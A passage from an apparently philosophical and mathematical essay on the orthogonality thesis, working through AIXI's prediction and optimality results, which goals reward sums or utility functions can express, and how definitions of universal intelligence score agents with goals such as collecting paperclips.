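which is greater than 0.5n when n is more than 4. An agent with five pulls left will therefore give up a sure ½ to find out what the right lever does. Nobody has to add a taste for exploration to AIXI, because the formula already counts the later rewards that information makes possible.

An agent's goal can still affect what it learns. An agent that wants to see as many ½s as possible will pull the left lever every time and never learn what the right one does. So two agents that form beliefs by the same rule but have different goals can end up with different beliefs, because they have collected different evidence.

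### What Hutter proved about prediction

Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the course of action it actually takes. The proof uses the mixture of probabilistic environments, in which the true environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)).

1. The mixture includes μ, so ξ(h) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(h) for every history h.
2. The ratio μ(h)/ξ(h) is therefore at most 2^(K(μ)), and its natural logarithm is at most K(μ) · ln 2, however long the history is.
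3. This logarithm is the sum of one term for each step. The expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared difference between the true probability of the percept that arrives and the probability AIXI gave it.

The expected squared errors over the agent's whole life thus add up to at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), or about 0.35 for each bit of the environment's complexity. Because this sum is finite even for an infinite life, the expected squared errors must shrink towards zero. For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 347, so the expected number of steps on which AIXI's probability is off by 0.1 or more is below 35,000. That is a small share of the agent's steps only if its life is long.

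The proof does not use rewards, and it holds whatever policy produced the actions, which Hutter calls "pure spectators". The theorem therefore covers the agent that counts zeros as well as the one that collects rewards. This supports the constructive argument more strongly than the lever example alone, because it shows that an agent's ability to learn how any computable environment behaves, at least within its own experience, does not depend on its goal.

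The restriction to the agent's own course of action matters because, to choose well, an agent has to compare the actions it takes with those it doesn't. The agent that collects ½s predicts every percept it receives perfectly, but its estimate for the right lever stays wrong forever. Leike and Hutter state more generally that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that convergence of predictions is therefore not enough to make AIXI's behaviour converge to that of an agent that knew μ from the start.

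### What "optimal" means

The original claims about AIXI's behaviour were bolder than the theorem about its predictions. The abstract of a second paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), cites "strong arguments" that the model behaves optimally in any computable environment. Hutter's main claim in the first paper was more careful. He wrote that "we expect" AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that it can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task, and that no other program could do so in significantly fewer steps. He presented this as a claim to support, not as a theorem, and admitted that it was hard even to specify what a proof should establish.

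Two of Hutter's examples show how hard it can be for an agent to do well in an unknown environment. In the first, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. There are two possible environments, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, so no agent can do well in both. In the second, exactly one of N actions earns a reward, as when someone has to guess the combination of a lock. Whatever order an agent tries the actions in, there is an environment in which it fails N − 1 times before it succeeds.

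What AIXI certainly has is the highest weighted average. Let V(π, ν) be the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν. AIXI follows the policy with the largest value of

Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all the environments in the mixture. "Optimal" in the strict sense means exactly this, that AIXI does best on average under its prior, and it does not mean that AIXI does best in each environment. The two levers illustrate the difference. For an agent with two pulls, the total rewards are:

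| Policy | If A is true | If B is true | Average (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the lever that pays | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Right, then the lever that pays | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Always left | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Always right | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

AIXI follows the first policy. If B is true, a machine that can only pull right earns twice as much as AIXI. But AIXI does reasonably well in both environments, and best in the one with more weight.

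Several of the original optimality results follow from the fact that AIXI maximizes a weighted average of expected reward across environments. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher average than AIXI, because every environment has a positive weight. AIXI is also "balanced" Pareto optimal, which means that if another policy gains in some environments, its weighted losses elsewhere are at least as large. Finally, AIXI comes first in the ordering Hutter proposed as a measure of intelligence, which ranks one policy at least as high as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every history. AIXI maximizes that quantity, so its first place follows from the definition. Hutter granted that somebody would still have to prove that the ordering is a reliable measure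 of intelligence.

Another theorem is more informative but applies to narrower classes of environment. Hutter showed that if some single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of a class, then so does an agent built like AIXI but with a mixture over only that class. Such classes include repeated games and slot-machine problems, in which an agent can always recover from a mistake. They do not include the class of all computable environments, because the choice between heaven and hell rules out any such policy.

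AIXI remains a theoretical ideal. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents it as a formal account of what it means to act intelligently in an unknown environment, and Google DeepMind's summary of the book calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". However, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's optimality results either depend heavily on the prior or rule out very few policies. The safest version of premise 2 in the constructive argument is therefore that AIXI learns to predict its own experience in any computable environment and plans perfectly given the probabilities it assigns.

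### Probabilities that sum to less than one

The probabilities that the mixture ξ assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few percepts and then stop, or go on computing forever without printing more. Such a program has weight in the mixture, but after its last percept it doesn't give that weight to any percept.

Suppose we add a third program, C, to the two-lever example. C is 5 bits long, outputs 1 on the first pull of either lever, and outputs nothing after that. The agent pulls left and sees a 1, which eliminates B. The remaining weights are 4/32 for A and 1/32 for C, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. If the agent pulls left again, the probability of a 1 is 0.8 and the probability of a 0 is zero. These sum to only 0.8 because C, which has the other 0.2 of the weight, outputs nothing on the second pull.

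Mathematicians call a function of this kind a semimeasure. An ordinary probability distribution divides the whole probability of a history among its possible continuations, whereas a semimeasure may lose some on the way. For an environment ν, the condition is

ν(h) ≥ Σₑ ν(hae) for every history h and action a

where the two sides would be equal for an ordinary probability distribution. Wyeth and Hutter call the difference between them the semimeasure loss.

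Removing the silent programs would solve the problem, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will keep producing output. One can instead rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. However, a computer can approximate the original ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and it can't do this for the rescaled version.

The missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, since its percepts would then end, or as a gap in the agent's hypotheses, some of which have stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this missing probability, called semimeasure loss, tends to match a real chance of death. Leike and Hutter, who work with rewards between 0 and 1, regard semimeasures as mainly a technical trick and say that nothing depends on the interpretation.

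With other goals, rescaling the probabilities can change the agent's choice. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a probability of ½ each time of ending the interaction before it pays. With discount weights of 2^(−t), always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Rescaling the probabilities would remove the risk of ending from the calculation. Always taking action 2 would then be worth 2, and the agent would choose it.

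If the danger stays the same but every reward is reduced by 3, the actions give rewards of −2 and −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2, and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3. The agent now prefers the dangerous action because it receives no more negative rewards once the interaction ends. In an ordinary decision problem, lowering the utility of every outcome by the same amount changes no choices. It does here because histories that stop early still score zero for the steps they miss. Anyone who gives such an agent a utility function therefore also has to decide how to score a history that ends.

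## Which goals the constructions accept

Premise 4 of the constructive argument is that the class of utility functions covers more or less any goal. Exhaustive search over a finite number of steps accepts any utility function defined on complete histories. AIXI, as Hutter defined it, accepts only one kind of goal, which is to maximize the sum of the rewards that arrive with its percepts. Giving AIXI any other goal requires expressing that goal as rewards or changing the formula.

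### Goals as sums of reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, often assume that rewards can express any goal. Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*: whatever we mean by goals and purposes, we can think of it as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to finite histories. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

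1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
4. *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
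5. *Temporal indifference*: putting the same event in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them, but it can't strengthen or reverse it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences meet the first four conditions exactly when some utility function represents them, so that a better lottery always has a higher expected utility. These four are enough to turn a goal into rewards if the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for an event t after history h is the change in utility that the event brings:

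r(t; h) = u(ht) − u(h)

These changes add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. The fifth condition is needed only for a *Markov reward*, which depends on the latest event alone and is the usual kind in reinforcement learning.

The agent that wants an even number of paperclips meets the first four conditions and fails the fifth. For this agent, a history with no clips scores 1 and a history with one clip scores 0. Adding one clip to the start of each history changes the scores to 0 and 1, which reverses the preference. A reward that depends on the history can represent this goal by assigning 1 to a clip that makes the total even and −1 to a clip that makes it odd, but a fixed reward per clip cannot.

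Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found similar cases by starting from policies. In one, a designer wants an agent on a grid to keep moving in the same direction and doesn't mind which. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all the others. The reason is easier to see in a smaller case, where an agent visits two rooms in turn, each with buttons 1 and 2, and the designer accepts either policy that presses different buttons in the two rooms. If both policies are optimal, then both buttons are best choices in both rooms, so pressing the same button twice is optimal too. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in worlds with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible.

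The difficulty on the grid disappears if the agent's state records the direction of its first move, because the designer can then reward it for moving that way again. AIXI's environment can be any program, including one that records the full history and gives each change in utility as reward. Some of these rewards would be negative, but adding the same amount to every reward fixes this without changing the agent's choices, provided that the interaction always lasts the same number of steps. Sums of reward are therefore less restrictive for AIXI than the results on Markov rewards suggest. The agent would still be maximizing reward, though, and whether that amounts to having the goal is a separate question about how reward signals relate to the outside world.

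### Preferences that no utility function represents

*Incomparable* options violate completeness. Someone might hold, for example, that justice and mercy are so different that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Values are *incommensurable* when there is no common scale for trading one against another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals that allow for either incomparability or incommensurability.

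An agent that gives one goal strict priority over another can violate continuity, because it has no common scale for the two. Suppose an agent wants above all to minimize the chance that somebody dies, and only then to make paperclips. It prefers ten clips to none, and no clips to a death. Continuity requires some gamble between ten clips and a death to be as good as no clips. No such gamble exists, because the agent considers any chance of a death worse than no clips, and removing that chance leaves ten clips for certain, which it prefers to none.

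An agent's preferences can violate independence if its goal limits risk. Suppose an agent wants as many clips as possible on average, as long as the chance of a fire is at most 1%. It prefers a safe plan that makes 5 clips to a plan that makes 10 clips with a 2% chance of fire. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its plan or does another safe job worth 5 clips. The risky plan now has an overall fire risk of 1% and an average of 7.5 clips, so the agent prefers it. Bowling and colleagues construct such a reversal for goals that constrain an expected total.

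These gaps weaken the reward hypothesis more than the orthogonality thesis, which needs some agent for each goal but not one formula for all of them. For the strict priority, exhaustive search could record two numbers at each tip of the tree, one for deaths and one for clips, and compare clips only when the expected deaths are equal. Working backwards still finds the best policy.

An agent with a limit on risk can't plan by working backwards, because the risk it may take if the coin lands heads depends on what it would do if the coin landed tails. But when there are finitely many policies, the agent can list them all and pick the best one that respects the limit. The same method works for any preferences between policies that contain no cycles, even incomplete ones, because there is always at least one policy that no other policy beats. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might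 have no such policy.

### Utility-based AIXI

Listing policies is no longer possible when the interaction has no last step. For this case Wyeth and Hutter define a utility-based AIXI, which replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function u over whole histories, finite or infinite. The agent follows the policy

π* = arg max_π E[u(h)]

where the expectation uses the same mixture ξ as before, with the same weights. The percepts no longer need to contain rewards. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which u is the discounted sum of rewards. Another special case is Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which explores because it wants to be surprised.

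Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous, which is a different condition from the continuity of preferences above. The function u is continuous if, for every infinite history ω, the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share ω's first n steps both approach u(ω) as n grows.

Any goal with a deadline meets this condition, because nothing after the deadline affects the score. A discounted count of paperclips meets it too. The goal of ever making at least one clip fails. A history without clips scores 0, but after any finite stretch without one, some continuations contain a clip and score 1. The long-run average number of clips per day also fails, because no finite stretch of the history affects it.

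Given continuity, an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from a mathematical property called compactness, and the argument unpacks as follows.

1. Let V be the smallest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds. Take an infinite list of policies whose expected utilities approach V.
2. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many policies on the list take the same first action. Keep those. There are also finitely many percepts, so infinitely many of the remaining policies agree about what to do after each possible first percept. Keep those, and continue with longer and longer histories.
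3. The choices that survive make up a new policy. For any number of steps n, there are policies arbitrarily far down the list that agree with it for n steps.
4. Because u is continuous, policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same expected utility. The new policy's expected utility is therefore V, and no policy does better.

Step 4 of the argument fails for the waiting example, in which an agent that first acts at time step t gets a utility of 1 − 1/t and an agent that never acts gets 0. The policies "act at time step 10", "act at time step 100", "act at time step 1,000" and so on have utilities that approach 1, but they converge to the policy of never acting, which has a utility of 0.

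*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen 2012) gives an earlier version of this example. At every step, acting now yields a utility below 1, while waiting leaves open policies that yield utilities as close to 1 as you like. An agent that compares these options anew at each step waits forever and gets nothing. Mennen proposes that the agent choose a tiny ε at the start, pick a policy whose expected utility is within ε of V, and stick to it. With ε = 0.01, the agent could commit to acting at step 101 and would lose less than 1% of the available utility. This agent is not optimal, but that alone seems a poor reason to deny that a highly intelligent agent could have the goal.

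An optimal policy can also exist when the utility function is discontinuous. For example, an agent that wants never to press a certain button has a discontinuous utility function, since a press could always come later. If the agent controls whether the button is pressed, leaving it alone is still an optimal policy.

### Paperclips without limit

With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is bounded, meaning that its utilities never exceed some fixed number. The standard paperclip maximizer's utility function is unbounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that, under certain assumptions, expected utilities are undefined for an agent like AIXI with an unbounded utility function.

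De Blanc makes two main assumptions. The first is that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a lower limit on this probability from the environment's description. The second is that the utility function has no upper bound, and that for any given number, a program can find an initial sequence of percepts that guarantees a higher utility. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

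The proof uses environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number printed by any of the first n programs on some list. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. For each n, there is an environment that is consistent with everything the agent has seen and later supplies percepts with a utility of at least B(n). The probability of this environment may be tiny, but its reciprocal is below a computable function of n, so B(n) exceeds that reciprocal for infinitely many n. For each such n, the environment adds at least 1 to the expected utility, and infinitely many such contributions cannot have a finite total.

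For example, if a program that predicts 10^1000 clips is ten bits longer than one that predicts 10^10, its weight is about a thousand times smaller, but it predicts 10^990 times as many clips.

An agent whose policies all have infinite expected utility has no basis for choosing between them. Its designer can avoid this by using a bounded function such as

u = c / (c + k)

where c is the number of clips and k is a positive constant. More clips are always better, and utility never reaches 1. But the designer then has to choose k, and k affects the agent's attitude to risk. Take the choice between ten clips for certain and an even chance of thirty. With k = 10, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.375, so the agent takes the ten clips. With k = 1,000, they are about 0.0099 and 0.0146, so it gambles. AIXI can therefore have many goals on which more clips are better, but not the goal on which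 twice as many clips are always worth twice as much. Premise 4 can afford that exception, because the usual arguments about paperclip maximizers need only an agent that always wants more.

### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

A utility-based agent also needs a rule for handling the probability that AIXI's mixture loses when programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter develop two rules, one that interprets the lost probability as the chance of death and one that interprets it as ignorance.

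Under the death reading, provably exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits. If u also assigns values to histories that end early, the agent can use this distribution to calculate an ordinary expected utility.

On the ignorance reading, the agent may divide the missing probability among the possible continuations in any way, which leaves it with a set of distributions. Wyeth and Hutter examine a cautious rule that values each policy at its lowest expected utility across the set. They concede that ignorance does not by itself justify this pessimism.

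If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two rules agree about sums of reward, because the worst continuation and death both give 0 forever. With other rewards they can disagree. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a dangerous one gives 2. Under the death reading, the agent prefers the safe action. A pessimistic agent that knows the only possible rewards are 1 and 2 assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the percepts stop. It prefers the dangerous action, because always taking it is worth 4/3, while always taking the safe one is worth 1.

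Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) adopt the death reading in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and show that, for an agent that maximizes reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. They find that an agent that knows its environment tries to avoid death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks death if they lie between −1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward therefore turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. On the ignorance reading, the subtraction would not change which policy is best, because every distribution in the set continues the history forever and every policy loses the same amount of value.

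This is compatible with AIXI having a definite goal. On the death reading, the shift lowers the value of a long life more than that of a short one, so it produces a new goal rather than rescaling the old one. Once u explicitly assigns values to histories that end early, the agent that tries to survive and the agent that seeks death each have their own utility function. The pessimistic rule is more restrictive. It gives a history that ends early the value of its worst continuation, so it can't express a preference for the interaction to end.

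AIXI's beliefs about death are a greater worry because they affect how well it would serve a goal that concerns survival. AIXI only observes that it has survived so far, so it keeps giving less weight to hypotheses under which it was likely to die. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the danger of dying on the course it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the real danger is. It may still go on believing that actions it has never tried would kill it.

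### Goals that the qualifier excludes

Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient, and one that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A consistent system of reasoning cannot prove its own Gödel statement, so this goal moves out of reach each time the agent improves.

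A utility function over histories cannot directly represent goals about the agent's own intelligence. A history contains only actions and percepts, so the function can score outward signs of intelligence but not the calculations behind the actions.

For the same reason, the constructions don't accept goals that prescribe a way of thinking, such as acting from spontaneous sympathy and never from calculation. Two agents that produce the same history get the same score, however they reached their decisions. Exhaustive search and AIXI also reach every decision by calculating, so such a goal needs another kind of agent. If the goal forbids planning altogether, perhaps no highly intelligent agent can have it, and it would be one of the exceptions.

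Goals about what might have happened raise a related problem. Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can make one better than the other. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assuming that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities. The tasks studied in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) include *modal* tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. An example would be always remaining able to return to the starting point. The history shows whether the agent returned but may not show whether it could have.

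Armstrong excludes some goals as too complex, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down and one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. An agent with unlimited time and memory could handle either, so this exclusion matters only for agents with limited resources.

Armstrong does not exclude contradictory goals. An agent can want to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". It would soon realize that this requires proving classical logic inconsistent, which he says mathematicians have occasionally attempted. If a utility function gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no history contains a success, every policy is optimal, so the agent has no reason to do anything in particular. For the agent to work on the problem as a mathematician would, its utility function would have to give some credit for serious attempts.

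### Every policy maximizes something

Every behaviour maximizes some utility function. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give a simple construction for policies that depend only on the current state. The agent receives a reward of +1 when it does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise, which makes the policy optimal.

The recipe extends to histories. For any policy π, let u(h) be the number of steps in h at which the agent did what π prescribes. In the workshop, choosing machine B and making clips is a poor policy for someone who wants clips and the worst possible one for someone who wants staples, but it maximizes the u defined from it. Even a stone maximizes a utility function that rewards lying still. If having a goal meant only that some utility function describes what a thing does, everything would have a goal, and premise 3,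 that the constructed agent has the supplied function as its final goal, would be trivial.

Armstrong avoids this by distinguishing prescriptive from descriptive utility functions. A function is *prescriptive* if the designer writes it into the program and the program uses it to choose actions. It is *descriptive* if an observer uses it to summarize preferences that the agent has for other reasons. Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for agents with a prescriptive function, because the designer can replace the function with any other. The scoring line in the workshop is prescriptive, so rewriting it changes what the machine makes. A stone's utility function is only descriptive, so writing a new one doesn't change what the stone does. Armstrong notes that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans have no clear and separate utility function to replace, and he gives other arguments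 for them.

Looking inside the program doesn't always settle which goal an agent has. As Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018, the same behaviour can be split into a planner and a goal in many ways. The workshop agent whose goal is the fewest clips maximizes the number of clips multiplied by −1. A programmer could also write an agent that minimizes the number of clips. With the same rule for ties, the two programs would act identically after every history in every environment. We could describe either one as a perfect planner with the goal of few clips, or as a perfectly bad planner with the goal of many. We could also describe either one as a planner that ignores its goal and follows a fixed list of instructions, in which case the goal could be anything.

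One machine would then appear at several points on Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals, and observing its behaviour could not show which point is correct. Most people would say that a machine that prevents paperclips in every environment, even when that is hard, is good at preventing them rather than hopeless at making them. That judgement seems right, but it relies on a view about what counts as intelligent planning.

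## Definitions of intelligence and whether the thesis is true by definition

Premise 2 of the constructive argument is that the constructed agent is highly intelligent, so its truth depends on what "intelligent" means. Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly instrumental rationality, though he adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being instrumentally rational in every domain. Armstrong uses "efficiency" for much the same thing, meaning success at achieving goals.

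This usage is common, and many entries in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) refer to success at goals. But one entry defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Exhaustive search and AIXI do not meet that definition, because they use unlimited time and memory. Another entry requires flexibility when goals change. An agent with one permanent final goal meets that condition only if changes in its instrumental goals count as changing goals.

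### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the best-known attempt to turn this idea into a formula, starts from the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This requires a way to give agents goals. Building a goal into an agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining goals in words would exclude even dogs from the test. Legg and Hutter instead use rewards, as an animal trainer uses treats. The environment sends a reward signal, and the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Tasks differ because environments reward different things, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

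The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The weights are the same as in AIXI's prior. An agent's score is therefore its expected reward under that prior, as *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) also explains, and AIXI has the highest score possible. Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in one environment with a small weight and badly almost everywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher.

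Averaging over environments separates intelligence from luck. In an example from Legg and Hutter, someone points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note whenever the answer is "Yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be answering "Yes" every time, but doesn't know that a "Yes" to that note means being shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but would do worse in most games.

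*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decision making, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights, which also depend on the choice of programming language. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such weighting assumes that environments can be compared and combined into a single measure. The other factor in the formula, V, is a bigger problem for the orthogonality thesis because it counts only reward.

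### A skilled agent with a low score

The two levers show the problem. The agent now gets two pulls. In program A, which again has a weight of 1/8, the left lever gives a reward of ½ each time and the right lever drops a paperclip into a tray where the agent can see it. In program B, which again has a weight of 1/32, the levers' effects are swapped.

Two agents share this prior and plan perfectly. The first agent's goal is reward, and the second's is clips. Because A is more probable, the first starts with the left lever and the second with the right. After one pull, the first can identify which lever gives reward, and the second which lever drops clips. If we sum over only these two environments, the scores are as follows.

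| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward collector | 1 | ½ | 9/64 |
| Always pulls left | 1 | 0 | 8/64 |
| Tosses a coin each time | ½ | ½ | 5/64 |
| Clip collector | 0 | ½ | 1/64 |

The clip collector learns as fast as the reward collector and plans without mistakes, but it scores lower than a machine that tosses a coin. Its only reward comes from a first pull in B that failed to produce a clip. If the same lever produced both rewards and clips, the clip collector would score as well as the reward collector, so its score depends on whether its goal coincides with reward.

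If Υ defined intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would be false, because an agent can score near the maximum only by collecting nearly as much reward as AIXI does, whatever else it might want. Legg and Hutter were aware of this difficulty. They describe an agent that acts at random as the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". They also grant that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly, but they made this system part of the environment for simplicity.

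### Agents that minimize or ignore reward

In the original definition, no agent can score below zero, because rewards are never negative. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allowed rewards from −1 to 1 and asked what happens to an agent that seeks punishment. They define the *dual* of an agent as one that acts as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. The dual of an environment is the same environment with the signs of its rewards reversed. Writing π̄ and μ̄ for the duals, they prove that

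V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

Suppose also that the programming language makes every environment exactly as simple as its dual. Such languages exist, because a language can require every program to begin with a keyword that specifies whether to reverse the signs. Under this condition, Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π), so an agent that minimizes reward as skilfully as AIXI maximizes it has the lowest possible score.

An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be zero. For example, a machine that always takes the same action may earn a reward by luck in some environment, but it receives an equal punishment in the dual environment.

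It follows that a perfect clip maximizer can also score zero. Take a utility-based AIXI that maximizes clips, sees them in its observations, and uses a prior with this symmetry. Even if it treats rewards as evidence about what will happen next, reversing the sign of every reward in its history would not change its predictions about clips, because each environment that fits the original history has an equally probable dual that fits the reversed one and shows the same clips. The agent would choose the same actions, provided it broke ties in the same way, so it is its own dual and scores exactly zero, as a stone does.

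Alexander and Hutter consider using the absolute value of Υ, which they say would agree better with Bostrom's thesis. Somebody who gets every answer wrong in a true-false test must know as much as somebody who gets every answer right, and we might assume that they meant to answer wrongly. Alexander and Hutter decline to choose between the two measures. In their view, Υ measures performance, and its absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently to one extreme or the other. Taking the absolute value gives a high score to the agent that wants as little reward as possible, but the clip maximizer still scores zero because its Υ is zero.

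### Scoring each agent by its own goal

The obvious fix is to replace expected reward with the expected value of the agent's own utility function. If each clip is worth ½, the clip collector at the levers then scores 9/64 on its own utility function, the same score the reward collector gets on its own.

The equality means little, however, because a utility function has no natural unit. If each clip is worth 5 instead, the agent has the same preferences and behaves the same way, but it scores 90/64. We can still compare two agents with the same goal, but comparing agents with different goals requires a common scale. One option is to give the worst possible policy for each goal a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. Both collectors then score 1, but so does a stone whose goal is to lie still, since nothing could do better at that. A measure based only on how well an agent achieves its own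 goal therefore can't distinguish a powerful mind from a simple object with an easy goal.

To exclude the stone, one can test an agent on many goals. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines *pragmatic general intelligence* as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a probability distribution over goals and another over environments. In outline, this is

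Σ P(μ) · P(g | μ) · V(π, μ, g)

where the sum runs over environments μ and goals g, and V(π, μ, g) is how well the agent achieves g in μ. The stone scores badly because it achieves few goals other than its own. Anyone using the measure has to choose the two distributions, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. Goertzel regards some specialization as realistic, because humans and practical AI systems are also better suited to some goals and environments than to others.

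A second version of Goertzel's measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, adjusts the result for the computing resources the agent uses, so an agent with unlimited resources would get no sensible score. Legg and Hutter reject such adjustments. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. They reply that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. Exhaustive search is intelligent by their standard but not by Goertzel's second one, so whether premise 2 holds for the constructed agents depends on which standard is used.

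A further problem with testing an agent on many goals is that an agent with its own goal may not cooperate. A paperclip maximizer has no reason to compose a symphony when asked. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips suggests giving the agent whatever it wants in return for doing the task. Suppose someone adds two clips to the tray each time a lever gives a reward. The clip collector now pulls the levers exactly as the reward collector does, and its Legg-Hutter score rises from 1/64 to 9/64. Its skill has not changed, so the earlier score reflected what it wanted. The method fails only for agents that want nothing anyone can offer. An agent that wants only to leave both levers alone would refuse any number of clips.

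### Is independence built into the definition?

If "intelligent" just means good at achieving one's own goals, a critic can say that the thesis is trivial because the definition allows any goal.

The charge is partly right. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result for a goal, some policy scores as close to 1 as you like for any bounded utility function, because 1 is defined as the limit of what policies can achieve. The exception is a goal for which all policies are equally good, which leaves nothing to measure. Under this definition, proving premises 1 and 2 for idealized agents takes hardly any mathematics. The proofs about continuous utility functions add only that some policy reaches the limit exactly.

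But a definition that leaves the goal open doesn't guarantee that a suitable agent exists. "Skilled at one's trade" leaves the trade open too, and it doesn't follow that somebody is skilled at turning lead into gold by boiling it. No definition settles whether a physical system could pursue a given goal with great skill, which is the question in premise 5, or whether such a system would need some special defect. Yudkowsky insists that the thesis is meant to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition".

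Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis would be false if the most capable makers of paperclips needed a second final goal, such as curiosity. Someone might predict this because a paperclip maximizer would want to look only at paperclips, never take an interest in electromagnetism, and so be bad at physics. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who makes this prediction claims to know a better policy for making paperclips than the agent does. An agent at least as good at judging policies as that person would study electromagnetism because doing so would help it make paperclips.

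AIXI supports his reply, since it explores without any built-in preference for exploring. The reply is less secure for agents with limited resources, because working out in advance what each experiment is worth takes a lot of computation. A mind that was simply curious might do better, though that is an empirical question.

Experts can also disagree about the thesis in a way that would make no sense if it were true by definition. Yudkowsky reports, warning that he may be misquoting, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to a rival view. On this view, only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful, self-reflective systems with limited resources, and human-friendly goals may not be among them.

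Another way to test the charge is to define intelligence without mentioning goals, for example as the ability to learn to predict what will happen. This definition doesn't build in independence from goals, so the thesis could turn out false. But by Hutter's theorem about prediction, which has a substantial proof, AIXI learns to predict its own experience whatever its utility function. So intelligence in this sense is independent of goals, at least for versions of AIXI.

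### Definitions that require reasonable ends

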